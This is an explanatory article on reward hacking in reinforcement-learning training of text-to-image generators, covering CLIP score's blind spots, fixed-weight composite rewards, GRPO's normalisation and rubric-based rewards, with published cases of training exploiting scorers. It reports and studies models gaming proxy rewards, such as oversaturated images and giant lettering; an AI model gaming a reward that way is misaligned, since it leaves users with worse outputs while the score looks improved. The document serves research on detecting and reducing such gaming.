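# How CLIP score and other composite rewards are gamed in text-to-image reinforcement learning, and whether decomposed criteria resist it

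## Background: training an image generator to raise a score

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written description, the prompt. Developers first train it to imitate a very large collection of captioned pictures, which gives it most of its ability. Many developers now add a second round of training, called reinforcement learning. The model generates pictures, a scoring program gives each one a grade, called the reward, and each update makes the model slightly more likely to produce pictures like those that scored well.

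People want a good picture that shows what they asked for. No program measures that directly, so developers train the model on a proxy reward, a substitute that can be calculated with little computation. One example is another neural network's score for how well the picture matches the prompt. Training is effective at raising the proxy reward, but the pictures sometimes get worse as the score rises.

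### How a picture gets made

Most current generators work by removing noise. The model starts from a grid of random values, something like the static on an old television, and changes it step by step into a picture that fits the prompt. In a diffusion model, the network has learned to undo noise that its developers added to real pictures. Flow matching is a close relative, and Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, describe it as the dominant approach in image generation. Its recipe is short. Mix a real picture x₀ with pure noise x₁ in some proportion t:

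x_t = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · x₁

A network then learns to predict, from the mixture, the direction from picture to noise, x₁ − x₀. To make a new picture, the sampler starts from noise at t = 1 and steps backwards along the predicted direction to t = 0. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which researchers often use for this kind of work, takes 40 steps by default.

The other family, autoregressive models, generates images roughly the way a chatbot writes text. The network picks one token after another from a fixed vocabulary of image tokens, and a decoder turns the finished sequence into pixels. The choice of family changes the training code substantially, but it matters much less for choosing a reward, because the reward depends only on the finished image.

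### The training loop

Reinforcement learning adjusts decisions, so using it on an image generator requires treating generation as a series of decisions. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) treats each denoising step of a diffusion model as a decision. Given the prompt, the step number and the partly denoised image, the model produces a slightly cleaner image. Only the final image receives a reward. Each step is a random draw from a normal distribution centred on the network's prediction, so its probability can be calculated exactly and training can raise or lower it. In an autoregressive model, each token is already a separate decision.

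Training in this setup uses only the scorer's output, not its internal workings, so anything that assigns a number to an image can serve as the reward. Black and colleagues, for example, used the size of the compressed image file.

Flow-matching models must be modified before reinforcement learning because their standard sampler is deterministic. The same starting noise always gives the same picture, so there are no random moves whose probability training could change. Liu and colleagues add a little fresh noise at every step, with a correction that leaves the overall distribution of pictures unchanged.

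In each round of training, the policy, which is the generator being trained, generates a group of pictures for a prompt such as "two red cups on a wooden table". The proxy reward scores each picture. The policy is then adjusted slightly to make pictures that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The next round starts from this adjusted policy.

The most common way of turning scores into pushes is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from DeepSeekMath, a project on mathematical reasoning in language models. For picture i with reward R_i, the group-relative advantage is

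A_i = (R_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

A picture's advantage is positive if it scored above its group's average and negative if it scored below. Implementations differ slightly in how they compute the standard deviation, and *OR Else* (2026) includes a small constant to avoid division by zero when all the scores in a group are identical.

Dividing by the standard deviation can give small score differences as much weight as large ones. Suppose four pictures score 0.30, 0.31, 0.31 and 0.32. The mean is 0.31, the standard deviation is about 0.007, and the best picture gets an advantage of about +1.4. If the scores are instead 0.10, 0.31, 0.31 and 0.52, the best picture still gets about +1.4. Scoring 0.01 above the mean, which may only reflect a quirk of the scorer, therefore pushes the policy as hard as scoring 0.21 above it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025)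 notes a related bias in language models, where questions that a model gets nearly always right or nearly always wrong produce larger advantages because their scores have a small spread.

GRPO clips each update, which removes any gain from changing the probability of a move beyond a set ratio in a single round. In the standard version, every denoising step of a picture receives the same advantage. Liu, He and Li (2026) point out in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* that early steps settle the layout and late steps refine the detail, yet both get equal credit for the final score.

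Nothing so far keeps the policy anywhere near its starting point. That is the job of the KL penalty. The developers keep a frozen copy of the generator from before this training, the base model, and subtract from the reward a cost that grows as the policy's output distribution moves away from the base model's:

objective = reward − β × KL(policy, base model)

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when the two are identical. In Flow-GRPO, it is, at each step, the squared difference between the directions that the policy and the base model predict, times a known factor. A large β keeps the policy close to the base model, while β = 0 lets it change in whatever way raises the reward. The penalty depends only on the size of the change, so an improvement incurs the same penalty as an equally large change for the worse.

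This kind of training has spread fast. Liu, He and Li count over 200 papers in the line of work that Flow-GRPO started in mid-2025. Developers also use it as an ordinary stage in building new models. *Lance* (2026), a model that handles several kinds of visual task, was trained in one stage with GRPO on 20,000 prompts, using a text-recognition program as the reward, to improve its lettering and the match between picture and prompt.

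### CLIP and the CLIP score

CLIP, a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021, is the oldest widely used scorer of how well a picture matches a text. One network, the image encoder, turns a picture into a list of numbers (a vector), and the other, the text encoder, does the same for text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two together on 400 million picture-text pairs from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs, compares all N × N combinations of picture and text, and adjusts the networks to bring the vectors of the N true pairs closer together and move those of the N² − N false pairs apart. The measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

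Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so every picture had one right text and 32,767 wrong ones. They had first tried training a model to predict the exact words that went with a picture, a harder task, but it learned too slowly. CLIP is therefore trained only to match whole texts with pictures. A vector good enough for that may contain little information about whether a picture shows two cups or three.

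Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned this similarity into a metric. With c for the text vector and v for the image vector,

CLIP score = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

The factor 2.5 is cosmetic. In practice Hessel and colleagues saw cosines between roughly 0 and 0.4, and multiplying by 2.5 stretches that range to run from 0 to 1. The cut-off at zero hardly matters either, since they never observed a negative value. In GRPO the factor drops out altogether: multiply every score in a group by 2.5 and the standard deviation grows by 2.5 as well, which leaves the advantages unchanged. (It does matter again once CLIP score is one term in a sum.)

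Hessel and colleagues built CLIP score to judge which of several machine-written captions best fitted a given picture. Their evidence that the score agrees with human raters is strongest for literal descriptions of photographs. In reinforcement learning, the text is fixed and the pictures change in whatever direction raises the score. A metric that ranks captions very well when none were written to raise the score can still be a poor target for thousands of rounds of optimisation.

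### Composite rewards and separate criteria

A composite reward uses one number to score the several things a good picture has to get right. People use the term for two rather different constructions, which *RubricRL* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares.

One is a mixture of scores with fixed weights:

R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_K R_K

Here R₁ might be CLIP score, R₂ the accuracy of any lettering and R₃ a realism score. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) lists the rewards that several published methods combine. DanceGRPO trains on CLIP and HPSv2.1, a model of human preference. AR-GRPO uses both and adds an image-quality model and a vision-language model that rates realism.

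The other construction is a single model that gives an overall verdict. The typical case is a preference model, which its makers train on human choices between pictures so that it can give any new picture one score. HPSv2 and PickScore are both versions of CLIP fine-tuned on such choices; ImageReward starts from BLIP, a similar vision-language model. PickScore's number covers both the fit to the prompt and the visual quality, with no record of how much each contributed. CLIP score belongs here too in a narrower way, since it folds every object, colour and relation in the prompt into one similarity. (These models also have blind spots of their own.)

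Any fixed-weight sum lets a gain on one score offset a loss on another. With two scores weighted at 0.5 each, a picture that gets 0.6 for fit and 0.8 for realism totals 0.7, and so does one that gets 0.9 and 0.5, so the policy receives the same training signal for either. Each term's influence on the advantage also depends on how much it varies within the group. Even at equal weight, a pass-or-fail lettering test that swings between 0 and 1 can outweigh a CLIP score that varies by a few hundredths. One remedy in the survey by Liu and colleagues is to compute a separate group-relative advantage for each score and add those up.

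Decomposed criteria, which most papers call a rubric or a checklist, score an image on a list of separate items. For the prompt about the cups, the items might be that there are exactly two cups, that both are red and that the table is wooden. A judge, meaning a vision-language model that looks at the picture, decides each item separately. RubricRL uses ten items per prompt, scores each one 0 or 1, and takes the average as the reward. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) instead learns one weighted set of rules from preference data and uses it for every prompt.

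Checklist rewards differ from composite rewards less than they first appear to, because the policy update still receives only one number, the average of the ten answers. A picture with the wrong number of cups that passes the other nine items still gets 0.9. However, each item is narrow enough to check on its own, and a developer can see which ones failed. Feng and colleagues stress this second advantage when they call the reward auditable. It is a good reason to favor checklists, but a model may still game a reward that developers can inspect.

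### What counts as reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, describe reward hacking as what happens when optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the old observation that a measure tends to go bad once people make it their target. Their formal definition concerns a pair of rewards. Write J for the average reward that a policy earns. The proxy and the true reward are hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

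J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

In words, moving from π to π′ is a step up for the proxy and a step down for what people wanted.

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot cleaning a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. If the reward counts only the attic, a robot that cleans the attic scores higher than one that cleans the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the second. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible. Their rule of thumb, drawn from cases like this, is that a reward can safely leave things out if together they matter less than any single thing it includes. Image rewards look unsafe by this rule, because a score for how well a picture fits its prompt leaves out hands, shadows, lettering and much else, which together surely matter more than one adjective in the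 prompt.

They also prove that, when all randomised policies are allowed, any proxy is hackable unless it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is constant. CLIP score is therefore hackable, and every preference model and checklist in use very probably is too, so the definition is a poor guide to choosing between them. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that knowing a pair of rewards is hackable does not show whether a particular trained policy turned out well or badly.

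*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) offers a more usable definition of reward hacking, relative to the base model. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour. Hacking has occurred if optimising that proxy brings the true reward below what the base policy already achieved. One of the paper's examples is average vehicle speed as a proxy for short commutes, which works for ordinary human driving but can fail when training finds a way of driving that people never use. Similarly, CLIP score may track faithfulness to the prompt well enough among images the base model generates, but training leads to images that the base model would hardly ever have generated, where the correlation may not hold. This is also the basic argument for a KL penalty, which keeps the policy near the region where the proxy was informative.

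The base model is a fairly lenient threshold, though. Skalse and colleagues describe a typical course in which the true reward first rises with the proxy, then falls while the proxy keeps rising. If training stops partway through that fall, the generator may still be better than the base model but worse than it was a few hundred steps earlier, so it is worth comparing it with both. For images, the true reward is ultimately human judgement. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) uses the term reward hacking for cases where scores increase but people find the pictures lower in quality or see undesirable patterns in them. In Flow-GRPO, Liu and colleagues also count a loss of diversity, where each picture may look fine but they all look alike.

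Reward hacking is harder to catch than a failure to learn, because the proxy reward rises as it would in a successful run. If the learning rate is wrong or the prompts are too hard, the proxy stays flat, which is visible on the training chart. A reward that never had anything to do with quality is a separate mistake, and checking how it ranks the base model's pictures should expose it before training starts. Reward hacking also differs from a run that raises the proxy but leaves the pictures about as good as they were, which wastes computing time but does no harm.

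A developer must choose a reward to train on, and needs a way to tell whether a higher score still means the same thing a thousand steps into training as it did at the start.

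## What composite rewards fail to see

Whether a rising score still indicates better pictures depends on the errors the scorer started with. Training exploits these errors without anyone intending it, because it reinforces any picture that scores above its group's average, whether the picture is better or the score is wrong. The errors come from both the scoring models and the arithmetic that combines several scores into one number and turns that number into an update.

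### CLIP and the order of words

CLIP's training does little to teach it how the things in a caption relate to one another. If an image shows a horse eating grass, few of the wrong captions in the batch will mention both a horse and grass, so CLIP can usually pick the right caption by recognising the two, without registering which is eating the other.

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, tested how well such models handle relations, attributes and word order, using more than 50,000 cases. In one test, the model was given a picture of a horse eating grass and had to choose between the true caption and one in which the grass eats the horse. CLIP got 63% on relations like this one, where guessing gives 50%. It got 56% on spatial relations alone, such as "behind", and 62% on attributes, where the false caption turns a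 crouched cat and an open door into an open cat and a crouched door. CLIP is somewhat sensitive to word order. Given a caption and four scrambled versions of it, CLIP picked the original 46% of the time on one dataset and 59% on another, where guessing gives 20%. The usual term "bag of words", which means that the model treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words, therefore slightly overstates CLIP's indifference to order.

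Standard tests had missed the problem because a model can pass them without using word order. Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled the words in the captions, or cut each picture into nine patches and rearranged them, and most models still matched pictures to captions nearly as well as before. The patch results suggest that CLIP score may also miss artifacts such as a hand joined to the wrong arm, since the matching depended little on how the parts of a picture were arranged. There is little direct evidence about small distortions of shape, though. *On the Limitations of Vision-Language Models in Understanding Image Transforms* (2025) cites work that found CLIP relies strongly on shape, but CLIP could still miss a sixth finger because the hand keeps its general shape.

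Some gaps come from how people write captions. According to *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026), people count small groups and write "several" for larger ones, and models do worse on larger numbers. People also tend to write "next to" rather than "left of", which depends on the viewpoint, and models find left and right harder than "on" and "under". CLIP ignores negation completely. It gets a negated object right almost exactly when it fails to recognise the object. A policy trained on CLIP score is therefore rewarded for drawing cars when the prompt asks for a street with no cars.

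Newer encoders have fixed part of this. Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on batches that also contained scrambled captions and very similar pictures. Its accuracy rose from 63% to 81% on relations, but only from 62% to 71% on attributes. *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) reports the same imbalance for a newer training method, with gains of 14.4% on relations and 5.8% on attributes. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes LIFT, which uses a frozen language model as its text encoder. LIFT helps when the false caption contains a different attribute or relation, but it still does comparatively badly when that caption only swaps words around.

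SigLIP, a later model of the same type from Google, performs strongly on two tests of composition in *Long Story Short* (2025), but newer models are not always better. *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could get several linked facts about a picture right at once. At one level of difficulty, SigLIP 2 scored 19%, compared with 29% for OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, and 41% for the fine-tuned model from 2022.

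Spatial relations have hardly improved. *Discarded or Unreachable?* (2026) tested several encoders on cases where only the arrangement of the objects is reversed, and the normal similarity score was right 50% to 53% of the time. Yet the encoders' responses to separate patches of a picture show roughly where each object is. A score calculated from those positions ranked the correct match first out of 21 in 37% to 75% of the left-right cases, compared with about 5%, which is chance, for the normal score. Much of the loss therefore seems to occur when CLIP condenses the whole picture into one vector and compares it with one text vector. CLIP also loses spatial information from captions. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) compared CLIP's handling of captions with a plain list of the words in them. CLIP kept 81% to 102% of the list's signal about colour, but only 16% to 22% of its signal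 about spatial relations.

For the prompt about two red cups on a wooden table, then, CLIP score will probably drop if the cups are blue, but may hardly change if there is a third cup. It can still be somewhat useful as a reward. When Feng and colleagues trained a generator on CLIP score alone, its accuracy on GenEval, a benchmark of short prompts about objects, rose from 46% to 53% for counting and from 72% to 77% for position.

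### Scorers that share an encoder

CLIP can also give very high scores to pictures that people would reject. *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (Freiberger, Kun and colleagues, 2023) shows that a single image can outscore genuine matches for many prompts at once, even when people find it unrecognisable or unrelated to the prompts. BLIP and SigLIP are vulnerable as well. The highest score a policy could reach is therefore higher than good pictures get, and the score does not show when training should stop.

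Adding other scores may not cover CLIP's gaps, because the usual candidates are built on CLIP or similar models. HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward all start from CLIP or BLIP, and BLIP was also trained partly to match images with captions. The common aesthetic predictor is a small network that takes CLIP's image vector as input. Fine-tuning on human choices changes what a model rewards, but the underlying encoder may barely represent the details CLIP misses.

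Ba, Zhang and colleagues, in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, describe one weakness that these models may have in common, which is that they underrate richly detailed pictures. Their explanation divides the information in a picture v into what it shares with the prompt t and everything else:

I(v) = I(v; t) + I(v | t)

They then approximate CLIP's similarity as

CLIP(v, t) ≈ I(v; t) / √(I(t) · I(v))

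Texture, atmosphere and background objects that the prompt does not mention increase I(v) in the denominator without changing the numerator. In an invented example, the prompt carries 4 units of information. A plain picture that shares 3 of them and contains 1 unit of its own scores 3/√(4 × 4) = 0.75. A richer picture that shares 3.2 and contains 5 of its own scores 3.2/√(4 × 8.2), or about 0.56. This is more of an analogy than a derivation, because CLIP compares the directions of vectors and does not measure amounts of information, but it does make a testable prediction.

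Ba and colleagues had a language model expand short prompts, then generated pictures from the longer versions. They measured how often each scorer rated these detailed pictures higher than pictures people had already preferred for the short prompts. CLIP did so 53% of the time and ImageReward 58%, not far from guessing. HPSv2 reached 72%, PickScore 75% and the aesthetic predictor 78%. The paper's general claim about preference models therefore holds much better for ImageReward than for HPSv2 or PickScore, which usually rated the detailed picture higher.

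The test is also partly circular, because Ba and colleagues define the detailed picture as the best one. Someone who asked for a red cup may not want an ornate kitchen behind it. Their user study gives some independent support. They trained a generator on a new score computed from the picture alone, and ten annotators preferred its images to those of the original generator 71% of the time.

*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives clearer evidence of shared blind spots. When the generator FLUX.1-dev was trained on HPSv2, its PickScore, ImageReward and aesthetic scores rose, although none of them was used in training. Meanwhile, the images became oversaturated, and their fit to the prompt, which Gemini 2.5 Pro judged point by point, fell from 61.3 to 58.8. The score from UnifiedReward, which is based on a larger vision-language model, rose too, so a common encoder cannot fully explain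 the shared blind spots.

Related scorers sometimes disagree. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, 400 steps of training on CLIP alone raised CLIP score by 7.3% but lowered HPSv2 by 2.8%, even though HPSv2 is a version of CLIP. A fall in a held-out score from the same family can reveal gaming, but a rise is weak evidence that the pictures have improved.

### Fixed weights as an exchange rate

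Fixed weights let a gain in one quality offset a loss in another, so the less faithful picture can win even when every score is accurate. Suppose a reward has two scores, beauty and fit to the prompt, each weighted at 0.5. Picture A gets 0.60 for beauty and 0.80 for fit, for a total of 0.70. Picture B gets 0.95 and 0.50, for a total of 0.725. B wins although it fits the prompt much worse, because its gain of 0.35 in beauty outweighs its loss of 0.30 in fit. In a group with only these two pictures, B's narrow lead produces two advantages of equal size and opposite sign, and the update moves the policy towards B.

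Reducing the weight on beauty to below about 0.46 would make A the winner, but that fixes only this pair. Training also tends to raise whichever score is easiest to raise. If adding warm light reliably raises the beauty score a little, while drawing five cups instead of four takes many attempts to learn, the total will grow mostly because the model adds warm light.

The same weights also have to serve every prompt, although a road sign depends on its lettering and a forest at dusk depends far more on atmosphere. Feng and colleagues call hand-tuned weights brittle across prompts for this reason. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* goes further and argues that a single global target causes reward hacking by itself, because the best attainable score differs from prompt to prompt. The loss it criticises subtracts the weighted rewards from a constant:

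loss = C − (w₁R₁ + … + w_K R_K)

The constant does not affect the gradient, though, and GRPO compares a picture only with others for the same prompt, so the argument does not transfer easily to GRPO. The differing ceilings still matter because once a prompt's fit score is close to its maximum, only the other terms can raise the total, and training keeps raising them.

A sum of rewards can still work better than a single one. When Wang and colleagues added CLIP score to HPSv2, the oversaturation decreased but did not disappear, and prompt alignment was 61.8, slightly above the base model's 61.3.

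### Tiny gaps and full-size updates

Because GRPO divides by the group's spread, even a lead of one thousandth produces a full-size update. Scores of 0.301, 0.300, 0.300 and 0.299 give advantages of +1.22, 0, 0 and −1.22, the same as scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5. (The advantages from here on use the standard deviation that divides by n − 1, as Feng and colleagues do. Dividing by n gives ±1.41 in both cases.)

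Wang and colleagues call this illusory advantage and consider it a root cause of reward hacking. They note that preference models often give almost identical scores to similar pictures for one prompt. HPSv2's scores had a smaller spread than UnifiedReward's, and training on HPSv2 went wrong sooner. This fits their account, but a comparison of two scorers is limited evidence. They also point to a factor of 1/σ in the gradient, where σ is the group's standard deviation. The gaps between scores shrink along with σ, so a group of near-identical pictures gets an update of the same size as other groups, even though the differences behind it may mean nothing.

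Their remedy, Pref-GRPO, drops the absolute scores. A vision-language model called UnifiedReward-Think compares every pair of pictures in a group and picks the better one. In a group of G pictures, the reward of picture i is its win rate:

w_i = (number of pictures that i beats) / (G − 1)

The method then divides by the group's standard deviation, as before. Four pictures with a clear order get win rates of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, which become advantages of about +1.16, +0.39, −0.39 and −1.16. The best of four near-identical pictures therefore still gets almost the same advantage as before. But the scorer now only has to pick the better of two pictures, which is often easier than scoring each one precisely. A picture that exploits the scorer and comes out far ahead of its group also gains less. With scores of 0.30, 0.31, 0.32 and 0.60, the last picture would get +1.50 from the raw scores but gets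 +1.16 from win rates.

Wang and colleagues' method raised the generator's score from 61.3 to 69.5 on UniGenBench, a set of 600 prompts they built, while training on UnifiedReward's ordinary scores raised it to 63.6. The method's lead was smaller on other people's benchmarks, with 70.5 against 67.3 on GenEval and 51.9 against 50.2 on T2I-CompBench. UniGenBench may favour the method a little, because the training prompts came from the same procedure as the test prompts. The claim that the method avoids the usual visual defects rests on sample pictures and automatic scores. The method seems fairly robust to errors, since flipping a tenth of the comparisons at random only lowered the UniGenBench score to 67.9. The extra comparisons raised the time for computing rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per training step with groups of eight, and from 5 to 22 seconds with groups of sixteen.

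Pref-GRPO changes both the arithmetic and the scorer, so Wang and colleagues also tested the change in arithmetic alone. They turned UnifiedReward's ordinary scores into win rates by ranking the pictures in each group. The pictures drifted much less towards the dark style that this reward had produced, but the UniGenBench score rose only from 63.6 to 64.3. The other 5.1 points of Pref-GRPO's gain came with the pairwise judge. Wang and colleagues conclude that relative comparison is the key stabilising factor. Their pictures support this for visual drift, but most of the improvement in fit to the prompt came from the change of judge.

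### Which weaknesses remain after splitting the score

The fault that comes most directly from using a single number is that a gain on one criterion can offset a loss on another. Separate scores would show that picture B fits the prompt worse than picture A. Averaging a checklist allows the same offsetting, but at a different rate, because the right number of cups then counts as much as any other item, however trivial.

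Dividing by the group's spread magnifies tiny score gaps, and Feng and colleagues do this with their checklist too. Its ten yes-or-no items rule out gaps of a thousandth, because scores move in steps of 0.1, and a group where every picture passes the same number of items produces no update. But each 0.1 step depends on a single answer. If three pictures score 0.8 and the judge wrongly passes one more item on the fourth, the fourth gets an advantage of +1.5 and the others get −0.5 each.

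Splitting the reward into separate criteria does not improve the scoring of counting or position if CLIP is still the scorer. A separate item for whether the cup is left of the plate is useless if the scorer is close to chance on left and right. Improvement requires a better judge, but many of the vision-language models that could serve as one process images through CLIP or a similar encoder. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) reports that LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model with a CLIP encoder, scored 63% on a spatial test where guessing gives 25%, and attributes vision-language models' loss of spatial information to the encoder. Current judges are much stronger but still depend on the encoder. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) found that a vision-language model handled composition better when its developers replaced the SigLIP encoder with an improved one.

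Decomposed criteria seem more likely to avoid the bias against detail. The answer to "Is the table wooden?" doesn't depend on what else the picture contains, so extra detail should not lower the score, though it raises the score only if a criterion covers it.

Shared blind spots could become more of a problem. Feng and colleagues use one model, o4-mini, both to write the ten criteria and to judge images against them, so if it misperceives hands, every criterion that involves hands may be wrong in the same way. The policy has to satisfy several questions at once, but the same model answers all of them, so a picture could still score well without being good.

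## Documented cases of gaming during training

In many published runs, training exploited the scorer's errors, and the resulting flaws depended on the reward. Preference models often led to garish colours, object detectors to bare scenes, and lettering tests to enormous letters. Most of the evidence is sample pictures and automatic scores, which show what the pictures look like better than how much people dislike them.

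### Early cases of repetition and excess detail

The first well-documented cases came from training that used the scorer's gradient, which is not reinforcement learning in the usual sense. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) calculated this gradient back through the denoising steps and used it to adjust the generator's weights to raise the score. When they trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the common aesthetic predictor with 45 prompts, each naming an animal, the pictures improved at first and then collapsed into very similar high-scoring images. Training on HPSv2 gave more colourful, less photorealistic animals. After a larger run on a mix of PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score, the generator almost always drew a raccoon washing dishes when asked to, which the base model did less than half the time, but it sometimes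 added elaborate detail when the prompt called for a simple style.

Clark and colleagues took the collapse as a sign of deficiencies in the reward. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) argues that gaming instead follows from maximising the average reward without restriction. Loss of diversity is the clearest example, because the best policy under that objective makes only the highest-scoring picture for each prompt, even if the scorer is perfect. The argument explains repetition better than ugly pictures, which also require a scorer that rates them highly.

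*Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues, 2024) compared five ways of training Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward, using 1.5 million prompts from real users. ReFL, another gradient method, raised the average ImageReward score from 0.17 to 1.29, while the paper's own reinforcement learning method reached only 0.85. Yet human raters ranked the reinforcement learning method first and ReFL fourth. ReFL's pictures were overloaded with detail and high-frequency noise (fine speckle). Zhang and colleagues suspected that gradient methods are more prone to gaming because they have direct access to the scorer's gradient. But their own method also produced grainy, less realistic pictures when they removed a term that kept it training on ordinary captioned images. After training on ImageReward, it also drew a narrower range of skin tones, and its distance from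 an even spread over four skin-tone categories grew from 0.567 to 0.659. ImageReward could not penalize this because it scores one picture at a time.

### Crossing curves in Janus-Pro

Hong and colleagues provide the most systematic account of gaming under reinforcement learning. They trained Janus-Pro, an autoregressive generator, in versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Training lasted about 3,000 steps, or three passes through the prompts. They ran it separately with each of four rewards:

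- HPS, the human preference score
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that searches a picture for things named in a text
- ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt
- HPS and Grounding DINO together

During each run they tracked eight scores, most of which were not part of that run's reward. The scores outside the reward show whether a gain on the training reward carries over to other measures.

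Training on one reward mostly did not improve the other scores. Training the 1-billion-parameter model on HPS raised its HPS and aesthetic scores, but its Grounding DINO and ORM scores clearly fell. Training on either Grounding DINO or ORM steadily raised the score used as the reward, but lowered HPS, the aesthetic score and DeQA, a measure of image quality. Three broader scores, PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward, showed no consistent upward trend under any of the rewards.

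The HPS run also broke down early, with scores beginning to collapse soon after step 1,200, so Hong and colleagues plot it only to that point. Someone who checked only the end of a planned 3,000-step run would have missed the period when HPS was still rising but fit to the prompt was already getting worse.

The larger model followed similar trends. Training it on Grounding DINO also raised its ORM score, which Hong and colleagues attribute to both scores rewarding recognisable objects. Agreement between these two scores is therefore weak evidence that the pictures have improved, as is agreement between two scorers built on CLIP.

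Crossing curves show that the gains were narrow, but they do not prove by themselves that the pictures got worse. A fall in the HPS score under detector training may only mean that the pictures lost some of the colour that HPS rewards, which could even be an improvement. The case for calling the gains gaming also depends on the pictures, which Hong and colleagues inspected for each reward.

### Saturated colours and a glossy finish

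The model trained on HPS made pictures with vibrant backgrounds and striking colours, often so saturated that they looked unreal. Objects were also less faithful and less well placed. Adding Grounding DINO to the reward made both scores steadier and raised them moderately, but the pictures still looked saturated and unrealistic. Hong and colleagues attribute this to training that was still biased towards raising HPS.

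Other generators drifted the same way under versions of this reward. When Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2, the oversaturation was severe by around step 160, and picture quality began to collapse while the reward was still rising. *DanceGRPO* (2025) describes the results of training on HPS-v2.1 alone as unnatural and "oily", and shows examples from both FLUX and Stable Diffusion. With the 2023 study that produced colourful animals, this makes four studies in which some version of HPS pushed pictures towards an artificial look, across autoregressive, diffusion and flow-matching models. The scorer is the common factor, so switching generators probably would not help.

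The resulting look can vary with the scorer. Wang and colleagues' UnifiedReward run produced a dark style, which a developer who checks only for bright colours would miss.

For the HPS run, there is also an outside measurement. WISE is a benchmark of prompts that require some knowledge of the world, such as "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival", which should produce mooncakes. GPT-4o grades each picture for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetics, and the overall score weights these at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Hong and colleagues report these results before and after training on HPS alone:

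| Model | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro 7B, base | 0.4340 | 0.5470 | 0.5528 | 0.4685 |
| Janus-Pro 7B, trained on HPS | 0.4160 | 0.4745 | 0.6530 | 0.4514 |
| Janus-Pro 1B, base | 0.2420 | 0.3550 | 0.3790 | 0.2783 |
| Janus-Pro 1B, trained on HPS | 0.2960 | 0.4515 | 0.6115 | 0.3587 |

The 7-billion-parameter model's scores fit the saturated pictures well. It gained 0.10 in aesthetics, lost 0.07 in realism and lost a little consistency. The overall score still fell, because aesthetics counts for only a tenth of it. An unweighted average of the three grades would have risen slightly, from about 0.511 to 0.515, and hidden the losses. A benchmark with fixed weights can therefore have the same weakness as a composite reward.

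Training on HPS raised all three grades for the 1-billion model, including realism, although it gave that model unnatural colours too. The small model may have started out so poor that it gained more from training than it lost to oversaturation. GPT-4o may also be fairly tolerant of strong colour. Anyone who read only the 1-billion rows would conclude that training on HPS had worked, and would have to look at the pictures to see the problem.

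### Bare scenes and giant lettering

A reward that checks for particular things can lead to pictures that contain little else. Janus-Pro trained with Grounding DINO or ORM as the reward made simpler scenes with the requested objects in the centre. These models matched the prompt better, but their pictures were less varied and less realistic. For a prompt about two red cups on a wooden table, window light or a worn tabletop doesn't raise a detector's score, and a cluttered background may make the cups harder to detect.

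*GDRO* (2026) shows a more extreme version in models trained with Flow-GRPO. The reward came from GenEval, which checks properties such as the number, colour and position of objects. Most of the images became flat drawings on plain backgrounds, with objects out of proportion and most other details gone. They still contained the objects, so they met the reward's criteria.

Lettering rewards show the same problem. A text-recognition program reads the picture, and the reward depends on how well its output matches the requested words. According to *GDRO*, Flow-GRPO learned to make the letters larger, bolder and straighter, which helps the program read them, while other parts of the scene shrank or disappeared. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) describes how text can take up a growing share of the picture until the model optimizes only for correct words, and the richness of the scene, its match to the prompt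 and the variety between pictures all collapse.

Models can game these rewards even when the program checks the image correctly, though people often regard such rewards as the safest kind because the check is usually accurate. The problem is that the reward leaves out most of what makes a poster good. For example, a poster with "OPEN DAY" in letters filling the whole frame contains the right text and passes the check, even if it is badly designed.

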